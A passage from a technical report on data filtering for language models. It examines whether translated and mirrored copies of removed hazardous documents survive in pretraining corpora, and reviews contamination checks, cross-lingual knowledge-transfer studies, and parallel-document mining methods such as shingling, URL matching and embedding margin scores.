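The developers of Apertus reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025, also using runs of eight tokens. They were checking their post-training data, the curated examples that teach a finished base model to follow instructions. When an example shared an eight-token run with a test question, they added up all the overlaps of at least five tokens and removed the example if the total was more than half the length of the question. This caught hundreds of translated problems. In one, the English and Urdu versions both ask the reader to simplify a fraction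 with three square roots in the denominator. Because the fraction is identical, the two versions match at 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Both accounts are correct, but about different texts. The fraction takes up far more than eight tokens when written out for a computer, and nobody translates it. Translated prose rarely keeps a stretch that long unchanged.

The same approach caught many more translations for the next version of the model. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the search flagged 9,114 examples in one multilingual dataset. The developers read 100 of them and found that about 71 were translated test questions, which suggests around 6,500 in total. They kept the one-half rule even though it also removed some examples that weren't translated test questions.

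For hazardous documents, this should help with texts that contain long stretches of equations, program code or chemical formulas, and with papers whose reference lists stay in English. It would help little with a protocol written mainly in prose, especially where translation has altered the quantities, as on JoVE's Spanish page. The search would also have to drop the rule of one half, because a reference list is rarely half of a paper. Without that rule, it would flag every paper that cites some of the same works, and someone would have to sort through them.

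*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check that depends less on shared words. Two similarity scores produce a shortlist of suspicious pairs, and a language model judges each pair. The developers tested the judge on examples they had altered by translation and other means. It recognised 87.5% of the contaminated examples in one case and 79.1% in the other, with one false alarm. The check removed 20,671 examples, or about 0.09%, from the post-training data. A web corpus is much larger, and the number of pairs to judge would depend on how well the similarity scores narrowed them down.

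The *MultiSynt/MT* team avoided the problem by searching for test questions in its English source pages before translating them. Only a developer that makes its own translations can do this. To find test questions in translations that other people have put on the web, a developer has to search across languages.

### Thirty-six readings and a few stray pages

Yao and colleagues trained models only on the test, repeating it 36 times, and evaluated them immediately afterwards. A translated protocol in a web corpus might appear only a few times among hundreds of billions of tokens. Experiments with English text show how much this difference matters.

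Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed English test questions into the pretraining data of small models. A model with 774 million parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (the standard "Chinchilla" ratio), scored 64.8% on questions that appeared four times in its training data and 49.2% on questions that never appeared.

The effect shrank with more training. In a model of 124 million parameters trained for 15 times the standard length, even 12 copies made no measurable difference. In another run, the researchers put all the copies near the start of training, and the model lost the benefit of 144 copies after further training on five times the standard amount of other text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which 144 copies still had a significant effect at that point, so it isn't settled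 how completely models forget the copies.

Bordt and colleagues also found that four copies of the questions raised the score of a larger model, OLMo-7B, by 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared within the first 13% of the remaining training. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in Deep Ignorance trained for about four times the standard length, and many commercial models train for more than ten times, so most of them should forget a page that appeared only once, early in training. Translated copies from many mirrors are a greater concern because they would appear throughout training. Bordt and colleagues found that questions repeated in this way tended to have the strongest effect, even compared with questions that appeared only near the end.

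These were exact copies in English. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a search for texts that share the content of test questions but not the wording, covering all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data. Such texts occurred naturally at an estimated rate of 4 items in 10,000, and fine-tuning on data that contained them at about this rate raised test scores substantially. Texts that were only close to the test questions in subject did not help. If this also holds for hazardous material, a translated copy of a protocol would matter more than a foreign-language page on the same topic. But the effect may be weaker for copies seen earlier in training, because fine-tuning comes at the end, when the model has little time left to forget.

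Another difference is that a test question has one short answer, while a protocol is useful only if the model learns many steps in the right order. None of the contamination studies tests whether models learn such sequences. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning tests suggest that a model needs more than a few pages to learn a technical field.

### Facts that stay in one language

A more direct test is to invent facts, put them into pretraining in one language, and ask about them in another. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, did this with 2,048 made-up facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic text. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in short texts that expressed it in different ways. Then they fitted a straight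 line to the results of multiple-choice questions in English:

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{En}} N_{\text{En}} + \beta_{\text{Ar}} N_{\text{Ar}}$$

Here *N* is the number of times a fact appeared in each language, and each β is the gain in accuracy per appearance. The ratio of β for Arabic to β for English gives the value of one Arabic text compared with one English text.

In a model with 360 million parameters, an Arabic text about a fact raised accuracy by an estimated 0.64% as much as an English text did. A thousand English texts raised accuracy by about 49 percentage points, while a thousand Arabic texts raised it by 0.3, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. The average for English and Arabic rose to 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters.

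It is hard to say from this whether larger models really transfer more. Gaber and colleagues also fitted a curve, which matched the data better because each extra text has less effect than the one before. The curve gave a value of 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one. They trust the straight line more because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another.

If the 5.9% is right and applies to every language, the thirty or so translations of a Reddit thread would teach a model about as much that it can use in English as two extra English copies would. They might well teach it less, because all thirty repeat the same text, while Gaber and colleagues varied the wording to help the models learn.

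An additional experiment suggests that so little transferred because the languages lacked shared tokens with the same meaning. The researchers trained models on two "languages" that were both English but used separate sets of tokens, so that "bread" in one had no connection with "bread" in the other. Nothing transferred between them. When the researchers replaced each Arabic word with its English dictionary equivalent and kept the Arabic word order, the value rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. Doing the same for Russian raised it from 1.9% to 23.3%. Sharing letters was not enough, since Arabic written in the Latin alphabet did no better than ordinary Arabic.

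Spanish shares many tokens with English, especially in technical writing, so training on Spanish copies may carry over to English better than training on Arabic ones, as it did for Yao and colleagues. Gaber and colleagues did not test any language that shares the English alphabet, and a partly shared vocabulary did not help much in their English–Arabic experiments.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, came closer to a filter that covers one language and misses another, though with the languages reversed. They took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian web text, after removing sentences related to 500 real facts. Then they asked about those facts in Persian, with five possible answers each:

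| Persian training text | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that contain both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% |

The thorough filter removed most of the benefit of the Persian text, even though the model could have learned the same facts in English. Some knowledge did transfer from English to Persian. The model answered 39.9% of the questions correctly in Persian when it knew the answer in English, and 24.4% when it did not. The narrower filter was less than half as effective, probably because neighbouring sentences still revealed the facts.

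Transfer also depended on how common a subject was in the English data. It was barely above the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, but reached 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. A specialised protocol with a few dozen translated copies would be near the low end of these counts. However, Oji and colleagues used a model with 572 million parameters, and Persian and English use different scripts.

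Some kinds of information seem to transfer between languages better than others. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), which used artificial languages, a small model transferred years perfectly but not cities, although it had learned both perfectly in the original language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo-7B mostly recalled facts that were frequent in its training data, whatever the language. Some rare facts transferred from English, mainly in relations that involve names. Scientific explanations are harder to judge. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tests models on facts found in only one language's Wikipedia, but it deliberately excludes science and other general knowledge.

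Taken at face value, the pretraining results suggest that translated copies do much less harm in English than Yao and colleagues' scores indicate. They also suggest that English tests are a poor way to check a filter. If what a model learns from Arabic text stays largely separate from what it knows in English, it could fail every English question about bread and still give the whole recipe when asked in Arabic. Later training may also connect the languages, since researchers have used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make models answer more consistently across them. A developer that filters only its English text would therefore need to run its hazard tests in every major language of the corpus and repeat them after post-training.

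## Google's 2010 search for translated duplicates among 2.5 billion pages

Contamination checks look for a few thousand known questions in one company's data, but finding translated copies of removed documents means searching billions of web pages. Uszkoreit, Ponte and colleagues at Google did something similar in *Large Scale Parallel Document Mining for Machine Translation* (2010). Translation software learned from parallel text, which was scarce, so they searched the web for more. They described the task as cross-language near-duplicate detection.

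Earlier projects had mostly relied on clues such as publication dates or page structure. Google's system used only the text. This approach suits a search for mirrors because their operators have no reason to preserve such clues.

### Translate everything, then compare

The system first translates every page into English so that it can look for near-duplicates by comparing words. Rare words identify a document best, but a rough translation program is most likely to get them wrong. Uszkoreit and colleagues therefore used rare phrases made of common words instead. For example, millions of pages contain "flour", "cold" and "water", but far fewer contain "the flour with cold water".

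After translation, the system works like this:

1. List the five-word shingles on every page, and build an index that gives the pages on which each shingle occurs.
2. Delete the shingles that occur on only one page, in only one language, or on more than 50 pages.
3. Pair up pages from different languages that share at least one of the remaining shingles.
4. Score each pair by the two-word shingles the pages share, giving more weight to rare ones.
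5. Drop pairs that score below a threshold, and keep the rest only if each page is the other's best match in its language.

Pairing pages by five-word shingles limits the number of pairs, and scoring those pairs by two-word shingles gives a better score because a bad translation preserves shorter shingles more often. In a small trial, also pairing pages by two-word shingles would have improved the F1 score by only 0.01 and required 42 times as many comparisons.

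For the score, let *F(d)* be the set of two-word shingles on page *d*, |*D*| the number of pages in the collection, and df(*f*) the number of pages that contain shingle *f*. The weight of a shingle is idf(*f*) = log(|*D*| / df(*f*)), and the score of two pages is

$$\text{score}(d,d') = \frac{\sum_{f \in F(d) \cap F(d')} \text{idf}(f)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{f \in F(d)} \text{idf}(f)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{f \in F(d')} \text{idf}(f)^2}}$$

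The score runs from 0 for pages with nothing in common to 1 for pages with the same shingles. An extra check discards pairs in which the shared phrases come in a very different order, mainly to prevent chance matches between long documents such as books.

### An example with three recipes

Suppose the whole collection consists of three pages, which read as follows once they are all in English:

| Page | Original language | Text |
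|---|---|---|
| A | English | Mix the flour with cold water and let the dough rest for 30 minutes |
| B | Spanish (a copy of A) | Mix the flour with cold water and leave the mass to rest for 30 minutes |
| C | German (another recipe) | Knead the eggs into the flour then let the dough rest for one hour |

The program translated the Spanish *masa*, which can mean dough, as "mass". Each page also has a separate button labelled "Save this recipe for later". With so few pages, the limit in step 2 has to be two pages instead of 50.

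The button's five-word label is a shingle that appears on all three pages, so the system deletes it. A and B share three other shingles, the first of which is "mix the flour with cold". A and C share only "let the dough rest for". B and C share none, so the system never compares them.

Two-word shingles that occur on all three pages, such as "the flour", have a weight of log(3/3), or zero. Those on two pages weigh log(3/2), or 0.405, and those on one page weigh log 3, or 1.10. A and B share seven shingles with some weight, and A and C share three:

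$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{7 \times 0.405^2}{1.69 \times 2.68} = 0.25 \qquad \text{score}(A,C) = \frac{3 \times 0.405^2}{1.69 \times 3.19} = 0.09$$

With a threshold of 0.10, the system drops A and C. It keeps A and B, which are each other's best match.

Google's system would compare two pages that share only 24 of their 250 five-word shingles, as long as one of the 24 is rare enough. MinHash would probably have missed such a pair even after translation, because with FineWeb2's settings it rarely matches pages unless they share most of their shingles.

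### Why the limit of 50 pages makes the search feasible

Let *c* be the limit of 50 pages, *m* the average number of shingles per page that stay within the limit, and *s* the average number of two-word shingles per page used for scoring. A page has *m* usable shingles, and each leads to at most *c* pages, so the system compares the page with at most *m·c* others. For the whole collection that makes at most |*D*|·*m*·*c* pairs. Scoring a pair means going through two lists of about *s* shingles, so the running time is proportional to

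$$|D| \cdot m \cdot c \cdot s$$

The length of a page limits *m* and *s*, and *c* is fixed. Twice as many pages therefore take about twice as long.

Without the limit, common phrases would make the search unworkable. If the text of a recipe button appears on one page in a thousand, it appears on 2.5 million of Google's 2.5 billion pages and would produce about three trillion pairs, minus those in the same language. Doubling the collection would quadruple that number. The limit caps each shingle at 1,225 pairs.

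With about 250 five-word shingles per page, the formula allows for about 31 trillion pairs. The actual number was about 50 billion because most shingles could not be used to pair pages. Of the 430 billion distinct shingles, 78% occurred on only one page and another 21% in only one language. Comparing every page with every other would have taken about 60 million times as many comparisons.

Extracting the shingles, scoring and filtering took less than 24 hours on 2,000 processors. That time apparently excludes the translation, which may well have needed more computation. *CDA* (2021), which describes a less computationally intensive way to match documents, lists translating all non-English text among the computationally intensive features of an earlier system.

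### Recall falls in a larger collection

To test the system, Uszkoreit and colleagues needed pages they knew to be translations of each other. They took them from america.gov, whose pages linked to their own versions in other languages. This gave 6,818 pages and 7,286 translation pairs. They ran the system on these pages alone, and then looked for the same pairs in the results for the full web collection:

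| Score threshold | Precision, reference pages alone | Recall, reference pages alone | Precision, full web | Recall, full web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

At 0.10, the threshold they chose, the system found 91% of the pairs in the small collection but only 65% on the web.

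One reason is the limit of 50 pages, which is 0.7% of the small collection but one page in 50 million on the web. A phrase rare enough to use among the reference pages may be far too common among billions. The limit affects short pages most because they have few shingles. It removed only about 0.8% of all shingles, but these may have included a good part of the useful ones, since only about 1% of shingles occurred in more than one language and common shingles are more likely to be among those.

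Uszkoreit and colleagues found that near-duplicates mattered more. Suppose the hobbyist also publishes a revised page, A2, which says "leave the dough to rest". The Spanish copy B is still A's best match in Spanish, but B's best match in English is now A2. The system keeps the pair A2 and B and discards the pair A and B, although both are correct. News articles caused much of this problem, because many sites carry slightly different versions of the same story.

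Some of the fall may come from the test itself. The reference pages included some in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, which the web collection did not cover, and the researchers don't explain how they counted those pairs.

Near-duplicates also lowered recall in a 2016 competition in which research groups matched English and French pages within the same website, using each page only once (Buck and Koehn, 2016, *Findings of the WMT 2016 Bilingual Document Alignment Shared Task*). When the organisers also accepted pages that differed from the right answer by no more than 5%, recall mostly rose by about three points. YODA, an entry that translated the French first and compared runs of two and five words, went from 93.9% to 96.0%. Near-duplicates probably lowered recall less here than in Google's search because the organisers had deleted exact copies and each search stayed within one site.

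### Dropping the mutual-match rule

Keeping only mutual best matches makes sense for translation data, because missing one pair matters little when there are millions more, while a wrong pair introduces an error into the training data. For a developer removing hazardous text, a missed copy is worse than a wrong match, because it stays in the corpus and a wrong match removes only one harmless page.

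Google's search kept only the best match for each page, a rule that is especially unsuitable for mirrors. If three mirrors hold the same Stack Overflow answer in Spanish, the original can be paired with at most one of them. The other two stay in the corpus unless they match another removed page.

Nobody seems to have published results for this system without the rule, so we can only infer its effect. Recall fell by 26 points between the two tests. If near-duplicates caused at least half of that drop, removing the rule would raise recall on the web from 0.65 to between 0.78 and 0.91. Lowering the threshold is a poor substitute, since going from 0.10 to 0.06 raised recall by three points but lowered precision by five.

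Dropping the rule could add fewer new copies than new pairs. If the developer has removed both versions of the hobbyist's page, the system already finds the Spanish copy through A2, so linking it to A as well finds no new copy. Dropping the rule helps when several copies exist in one language, or when the English version closest to the copy is not among the removed documents.

The loss of precision is harder to estimate. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, tested a similar rule when matching English and German sentences by embeddings. With a simple similarity score, requiring a match in both directions raised precision from 78.9% to 84.9%. Recall also rose, from 75.1% to 80.8%, because they chose a new threshold for each method. With a better score, the rule barely changed precision or recall. This suggests that a developer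 could drop the rule with little loss of precision if the score separates translations well from other pages, though the test doesn't show what happens among large numbers of near-duplicates.

Google's precision measure would also exaggerate the loss. It counts a pair as wrong if one page is in the reference set and the other is not its listed translation. A French page from america.gov paired with an English reprint on another site would count as an error, even though a developer trying to remove that article would want this match.

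The number of comparisons limits how many pages a developer could delete by mistake. The search made 50 billion comparisons among 2.5 billion pages, so each page was compared with at most 40 others on average. At that rate, 10,000 removed documents would have about 400,000 candidates, and deleting all of them regardless of score would remove 0.016% of the collection. Long technical documents probably have more candidates than average, but the Deep Ignorance models did well on general tests even though over 8% of the documents had been removed from their training data.

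The limit of 50 pages is a more serious problem for removal, because it applies to pages in all languages combined. A Reddit thread in English and 30 translations make 31 pages, and two crawls of each make 62. Any phrase that comes out the same in most of these translations would exceed the limit, so the system could miss the documents with the most copies. A developer could merge duplicates within each language first, or raise the limit for shingles from removed documents.

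### Machine-made copies and other languages

The america.gov pages are an easy test in some ways. They come from one well-organised site that kept track of its translations, and a government publisher probably used human translators. A garbled machine translation on a mirror site might be harder to find. It might also be easier, if a literal translation ends up closer to the original wording when translated back into English.

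A year later, other Google researchers showed that the method finds machine-translated pages. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, used it to collect pages paired with English ones, then searched the collected pages' source code for translation plug-ins. Pages with plug-ins supplied 50.6% of the Tagalog material, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician, the three highest shares. These figures don't give a recall rate, because nobody knows how many machine-translated pages the system missed.

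These pages contaminated Google's training data, because translation software that learns from its own output repeats its own mistakes. Venugopal and colleagues proposed watermarking the translations by having the software choose among almost equally good options in a way that leaves a statistical pattern. This would let Google recognise its own translations on the web, but other developers would need the secret method to do the same.

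The search can work even when the first translation into English is quite bad. Uszkoreit and colleagues trained versions of their Czech–English program on as little as one thirty-second of its data. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 21.6 to 12.6 on one test. They used each version to search for parallel text, then trained new translation software on what it found. The new software scored 29.3 with the best version and 28.8 with the worst. This test measures recall only indirectly, but a sharp drop in the number of good pairs should have lowered the score.

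Translation may matter less within a single website. In their own entry to the 2016 competition, described in *Quick and Reliable Document Alignment via TF/IDF-weighted Cosine Distance*, Buck and Koehn (2016) also compared French and English pages without translating them, so only names, numbers and leftover English could match. Recall was only five to eight points lower than with translation. But the method only had to tell each page apart from others on the same site. Across the whole web, a bread protocol that shares "500 g" and "24 °C" with its Spanish copy also shares them with many other recipes.

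The 2010 web collection covered only Czech, English, French, German, Hungarian and Spanish, which all use the Latin alphabet. The team also tried the method on Arabic and Chinese news collections, where the text it found improved translation about as much as text found by an older method that needed publication dates. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) reports that Google had a corpus of 25 billion sentence pairs between English and 102 other languages, and cites the 2010 work for it. The amount per language ranged from tens of thousands of pairs to almost two billion, so the method can extend beyond the original six languages, but it may find little text in small languages.

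Researchers still translate documents before matching them. *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2024) describes a search for parallel text that translates the non-English sentences into English, matches whole documents by their weighted words, and then aligns individual sentences.

InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a language model, Gemma3 27B, to translate FineWeb2 text in more than 500 languages into English. Each entry contains the original text, the translation and a reference to the Common Crawl source. A developer could search the English translations for documents it had removed, without having to translate the pages itself, and trace any matches back to the foreign pages. But Hugging Face processed at most 50 billion tokens per language,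 so a search could miss copies in the languages with the most text.

The dataset could also bring removed documents back into English. If the Spanish bread protocol is among the translated pages, the dataset includes a new English version of it. InfoQ reports that the English side can serve as extra training data for English-only models. A developer that uses the English text this way should run its hazard filter again, even if it already filtered the English originals.

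## Finding translations in Common Crawl by address and by embedding

Google ran its 2010 search on its own copy of the web, which other developers can't use. In 2019 two teams at Facebook mined translations from Common Crawl, the public archive behind most of the corpora described so far. One team compared web addresses, and the other compared the meaning of sentences. Both wanted training data for translation software. Unlike comparing meaning, comparing addresses can only find a translation on the same site as the original, which matters to a developer looking for unauthorised copies.

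### Matching addresses

*CCAligned* (El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2019) draws on 68 snapshots from 2013 to 2020, which contained 169.4 billion documents, many of them repeat visits to the same address. Keeping one version per address left 29.6 billion. El-Kishky's team kept the longest version, partly because pages get shorter when someone deletes content. If the hobbyist had replaced the bread protocol with a one-line notice in 2018, this rule would have kept the full protocol from an earlier crawl.

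The program then strips language codes from the addresses. On the hobbyist's site, "/en/protocol" and "/es/protocol" both become "/protocol", so the program pairs the two pages. It also accepts a pair if only one address has a code. The only check on the content is that a classifier's guess at each page's language must match the code in its address, and the program doesn't compare the two texts. A half-translated page like JoVE's Spanish protocol could fail this check if the classifier labelled it English.

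This produced 392 million pairs, 100 million of them with English on one side. Bilingual judges reviewed 180 of the English pairs, 30 in each of six languages, and accepted 84.4% by majority vote. Many of the rejected pairs had probably been translations when the crawler visited. In 40% of the rejected pairs, the live page had changed or redirected elsewhere, and in another 20%, one page was a shorter version of the other. After a second round of judging for these pairs, precision rose to 94.5%.

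El-Kishky and colleagues describe the rule as having high precision and low recall. It misses a translation on the same site if the site also translates the words in its addresses, such as "protocol" to "protocolo". It also misses language codes that aren't on the team's list of patterns, although a developer could add Reddit's "tl=" if it is missing.

Matching addresses can't find a copy on another site because the address includes the site's name. Stripping "/es/" from a mirror's address leaves the mirror's name, which doesn't match the name of the hobbyist's site. Comparing only the part after the site's name would not help much, since many sites have a page called "/about" and a mirror's operator can give pages any name.

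Address matching still works for well-organised publishers. *OpenWHO* (2025) describes a collection of health courses whose developers found each page's translations by changing the language code in its address. Address matching could also link a mirror's language editions to one another, but not to the original.

### Comparing sentences across the whole collection

*CCMatrix* (Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues, 2019) matched sentences by their embeddings, regardless of their web addresses. It took 32.7 billion unique sentences in 38 languages from ten Common Crawl snapshots and used LASER, a multilingual embedding model, to turn each one into 1,024 numbers. Searching for each sentence's nearest neighbours in other languages produced 4.5 billion pairs, including 661 million with English. Thompson and colleagues later worked from a larger version of the same collection.

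Schwenk and colleagues call this global mining. Local mining, which takes less computation, first pairs pages that are likely to match and then compares sentences only within those pairs. If the first step fails to pair the hobbyist's page with the mirror's, local mining never compares their sentences, but global mining can still find the mirror's copy.

But a search can only find a copy that is in the collection. Schwenk and colleagues searched text after a quality filter had removed pages that didn't read enough like Wikipedia, and they left out sentences of more than 500 characters. These steps could have removed a badly garbled translation before the search began, so a developer should search the text it actually trains on rather than a cleaned-up version made for translators.

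The team searched only from German to English because looking up 8.7 billion English sentences in an index of German ones would have taken too much computation. A developer with 10,000 removed documents would need to look up only about 490,000 English sentences per language, assuming the DocHPLT average of about 49 sentences per document.

### The margin score

Embedding models usually measure how alike two sentences are by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A fixed cut-off works poorly, because some sentences have many close neighbours and others have few. Schwenk and colleagues used a margin score instead, which divides the similarity of a pair by the average similarity of each sentence to its nearest neighbours:

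$$\text{margin}(x,y)=\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A_x+A_y)}$$

Here *A* with subscript *x* is the average similarity between sentence *x* and its *k* nearest neighbours in the other language, and *A* with subscript *y* is the same for sentence *y*. The team set *k* to 16 and kept pairs that scored above 1.06. These invented values show how it works:

| Pair | Similarity | Neighbours of *x* | Neighbours of *y* | Margin |
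|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bread sentence and its Spanish copy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| "Preheat the oven" and a Spanish sentence about preheating a pan | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| The bread sentence and one of 16 differing Spanish copies | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.03 |

For the first pair, the score is 0.90 divided by the average of 0.80 and 0.84, or 1.10. The sentences about preheating are more similar to each other, but they are about as close to many other sentences, so their score is too low to be accepted.

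The last row is a problem for anyone removing documents. If 16 mirrors each publish a slightly different Spanish version, all of the original's nearest neighbours are copies. None stands out from the others, so none scores high enough to be accepted. Identical copies don't cause this problem, because Schwenk and colleagues had merged them. They also raised *k* from the 4 used in earlier work, because a larger collection would contain more valid translations of each sentence. A developer who expects many mirrors could raise *k* further.

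### What a compressed index loses

Storing 1,024 numbers for each of 32.7 billion sentences would take about 130 terabytes. Comparing each of three billion Japanese sentences with each of 2.9 billion Russian ones involves 8.7 quintillion pairs, which would have taken a machine with eight graphics processors more than six months.

Schwenk and colleagues made the search practical with FAISS, an open-source search library. It compresses the embeddings by cutting each list of numbers into pieces and replacing each piece with a short code for the most similar piece in a table. This reduced the total to about two terabytes, or about 64 bytes per sentence. FAISS also sorts the sentences into 65,536 cells of similar embeddings, so a search can be limited to the cells closest to the query. In an index of three billion sentences, each cell holds about 46,000 on average.

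Both shortcuts can lose a correct match. The Spanish copy may be just inside a cell that the search skips, or the rounding may rank it below 16 slightly worse candidates. Thompson and colleagues mention this loss of recall as a limitation of the collection. The size of the loss is unclear because Schwenk and colleagues judged their pairs mainly by training translation software on them. The software did very well, so the pairs were good, but this test doesn't measure how many others the search missed.

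A developer could measure the loss by planting known translations in the collection and comparing the compressed search with an exact one on a sample.

### From sentences to documents

Since unrelated recipes share sentences, the developer has to record which pages each sentence came from and then count the matches for each pair of pages. Suryanarayanan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pralekha*, turn the count into a score they call the document alignment coefficient:

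$$\text{DAC}=\frac{2 \times \text{matched sentences}}{\text{sentences in page 1}+\text{sentences in page 2}}$$

If the bread protocol has 40 sentences and the mirror's page has 60, including advertisements, 30 matches give a score of (2 × 30)/(40 + 60), or 0.6. Two unrelated 40-sentence recipes that share two stock sentences score (2 × 2)/(40 + 40), or 0.05.

Suryanarayanan and colleagues tested the score on Indian government press releases and radio scripts in English and 11 other languages, mixed with half as many documents that had no translation. They compared it with the usual shortcut of combining a document's sentence embeddings into one list of numbers. The results below use LaBSE, an embedding model that Google researchers developed for matching translations:

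| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One embedding per document, best weighting | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Matched sentences, score of at least 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Matched sentences, score of at least 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.29 |

For translation data, the method in the second row is clearly the best. A developer removing documents might prefer the method in the first row, because it finds slightly more copies with far fewer comparisons. The developer could then count matching sentences only for the pairs it finds.

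Recall was only 66%, which suggests that the sentences the search misses are concentrated in certain documents. If the misses were independent, counting sentences would make up for an imperfect index. Even if a search found each matching sentence only 30% of the time, two 40-sentence versions of a protocol would still share the four matches needed for a score of 0.1 in 99.9% of cases. The misses may be concentrated because the program uses each sentence only once, so similar press releases compete for the same matches, as several mirrors of one protocol would.

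The formula also scores too low when a short protocol sits inside a long page. If 35 of the protocol's 40 sentences appear in a Spanish page of 1,000 sentences, the score is 70/1,040, or 0.07, below even the low threshold. Dividing the number of matched sentences by the length of the removed document alone gives 35/40, or 0.88. Broder made the same distinction in 1997 when he defined containment separately from resemblance.

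For DocHPLT, Dayyán O'Brien and colleagues use a related measure called alignment density, which is the number of matches divided by the length of the longer page. Average density ranged from 0.15 for Marathi to 0.45 for Afrikaans. A density of exactly 1 may indicate machine translation, but they found no consistent relationship between density and translation quality, so density is weak evidence about any one page.

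The order of the matches also helps identify copies. *OmniAlign* (2026) describes a program that links sentence matches into a sequence running through both documents, then allows one sentence to match several. Two bread protocols by different people may share a dozen instructions, but a copy should match the original in the same order, with few gaps.

*BiMax* (Wang, 2025) scores a pair of documents by finding the best match for each sentence in the other document, in both directions. On the 2016 competition data, this was about as accurate as an older method and roughly 100 times faster. In an earlier paper on the method, Wang, Utsuro and Nagata describe document alignment as pairing pages within the same web domain, so this test provides little evidence about finding copies on other domains.

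These methods are much better than those of 2019. When El-Kishky and colleagues tested LASER on pages within the same site, their best method found 16% of the Marathi translations and 34% of the Tamil ones. Suryanarayanan and colleagues found 74% of the Marathi translations and 66% of the Tamil ones on data from the same collection, but they designed their test differently.

### LASER's preference for machine translation

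Thompson and colleagues found that LASER gives machine translations higher scores for similarity to the source than human translations. They compared the output of five online translation systems with professional translations of the same sentences. From English to German, the average similarity was 0.895 for machine translations and 0.867 for human ones. Across language pairs, the difference averaged about 0.028 and ranged from 0.009 for French to German to 0.039 for English to Japanese. They think machine translations probably score higher because LASER comes from a small translation model.

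The search's preference for machine translations hinders people who want human ones, but it could help a developer looking for machine-made copies. For example, if a human translation has a similarity of 0.86 and its neighbours average 0.82, its margin is 1.05, just too low for the search to keep it. A machine translation would have a similarity of about 0.89 and a margin of 1.08, so the search would keep it.

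The advantage would shrink if the neighbours were machine translations too, because the average in the denominator would rise. It may also be smaller for old mirrors, since the online systems dated from 2022 and were probably better than the software behind many clones. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer embedding models. Janeiro and colleagues' model, OmniSONAR, was also trained partly to translate, so it could have the same bias.

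### Current embedding models

Janeiro and colleagues compared OmniSONAR with older models at finding the English translation of a sentence. The table shows how often each model picked the wrong one:

| Model | 80 languages | 80 languages, with near misses | 177 languages, mixed texts | 1,560 languages, Bible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSONAR | 0.1% | 3.0% | 16.4% | 3.9% |
| SONAR | 0.2% | 9.9% | 32.2% | 68.7% |
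| LaBSE | 1.1% | 16.6% | 31.6% | 80.3% |
| Multilingual E5 (large) | 0.3% | 22.3% | 31.8% | 72.4% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 9.0% | 44.4% | 53.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding (0.6B) | 13.3% | 60.4% | 54.8% | 85.4% |

LaBSE is far better than EmbeddingGemma at finding translations here, although EmbeddingGemma was the best model at answering questions about chemical patents in another language and LaBSE did poorly. Searching for a translation is a different task from searching for an answer, so a developer who picks a model from a general search ranking could pick a bad one for finding copies.

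The near misses are English sentences with small changes, such as a different name or an opposite word. Choosing one of them is an error when collecting translation data, but it matters much less for removal, because a bread protocol that differs from the removed one only in its oven temperature is probably a version of it. Confusing a copy with an unrelated text on the same subject is a more serious mistake for removal.

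Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025) came closer to testing this in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*. For German and French news sentences, they had GPT-4 write four alternatives to each translation, similar in topic and wording but different in meaning. LaBSE chose the true translation 94.4% of the time and the large E5 model 91.2%. When they first translated both sides into English, LaBSE's score fell to 91.8%, mostly because the translation software replaced specific terms with broader ones. Google's 2010 method also translates first, so it might lose some of the vocabulary that distinguishes one technical text from another.

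Choosing among five sentences is easier than searching the web, where thousands of pages may discuss the same technique. No test seems to measure how often current models mistake one whole document for another on the same subject at that scale.

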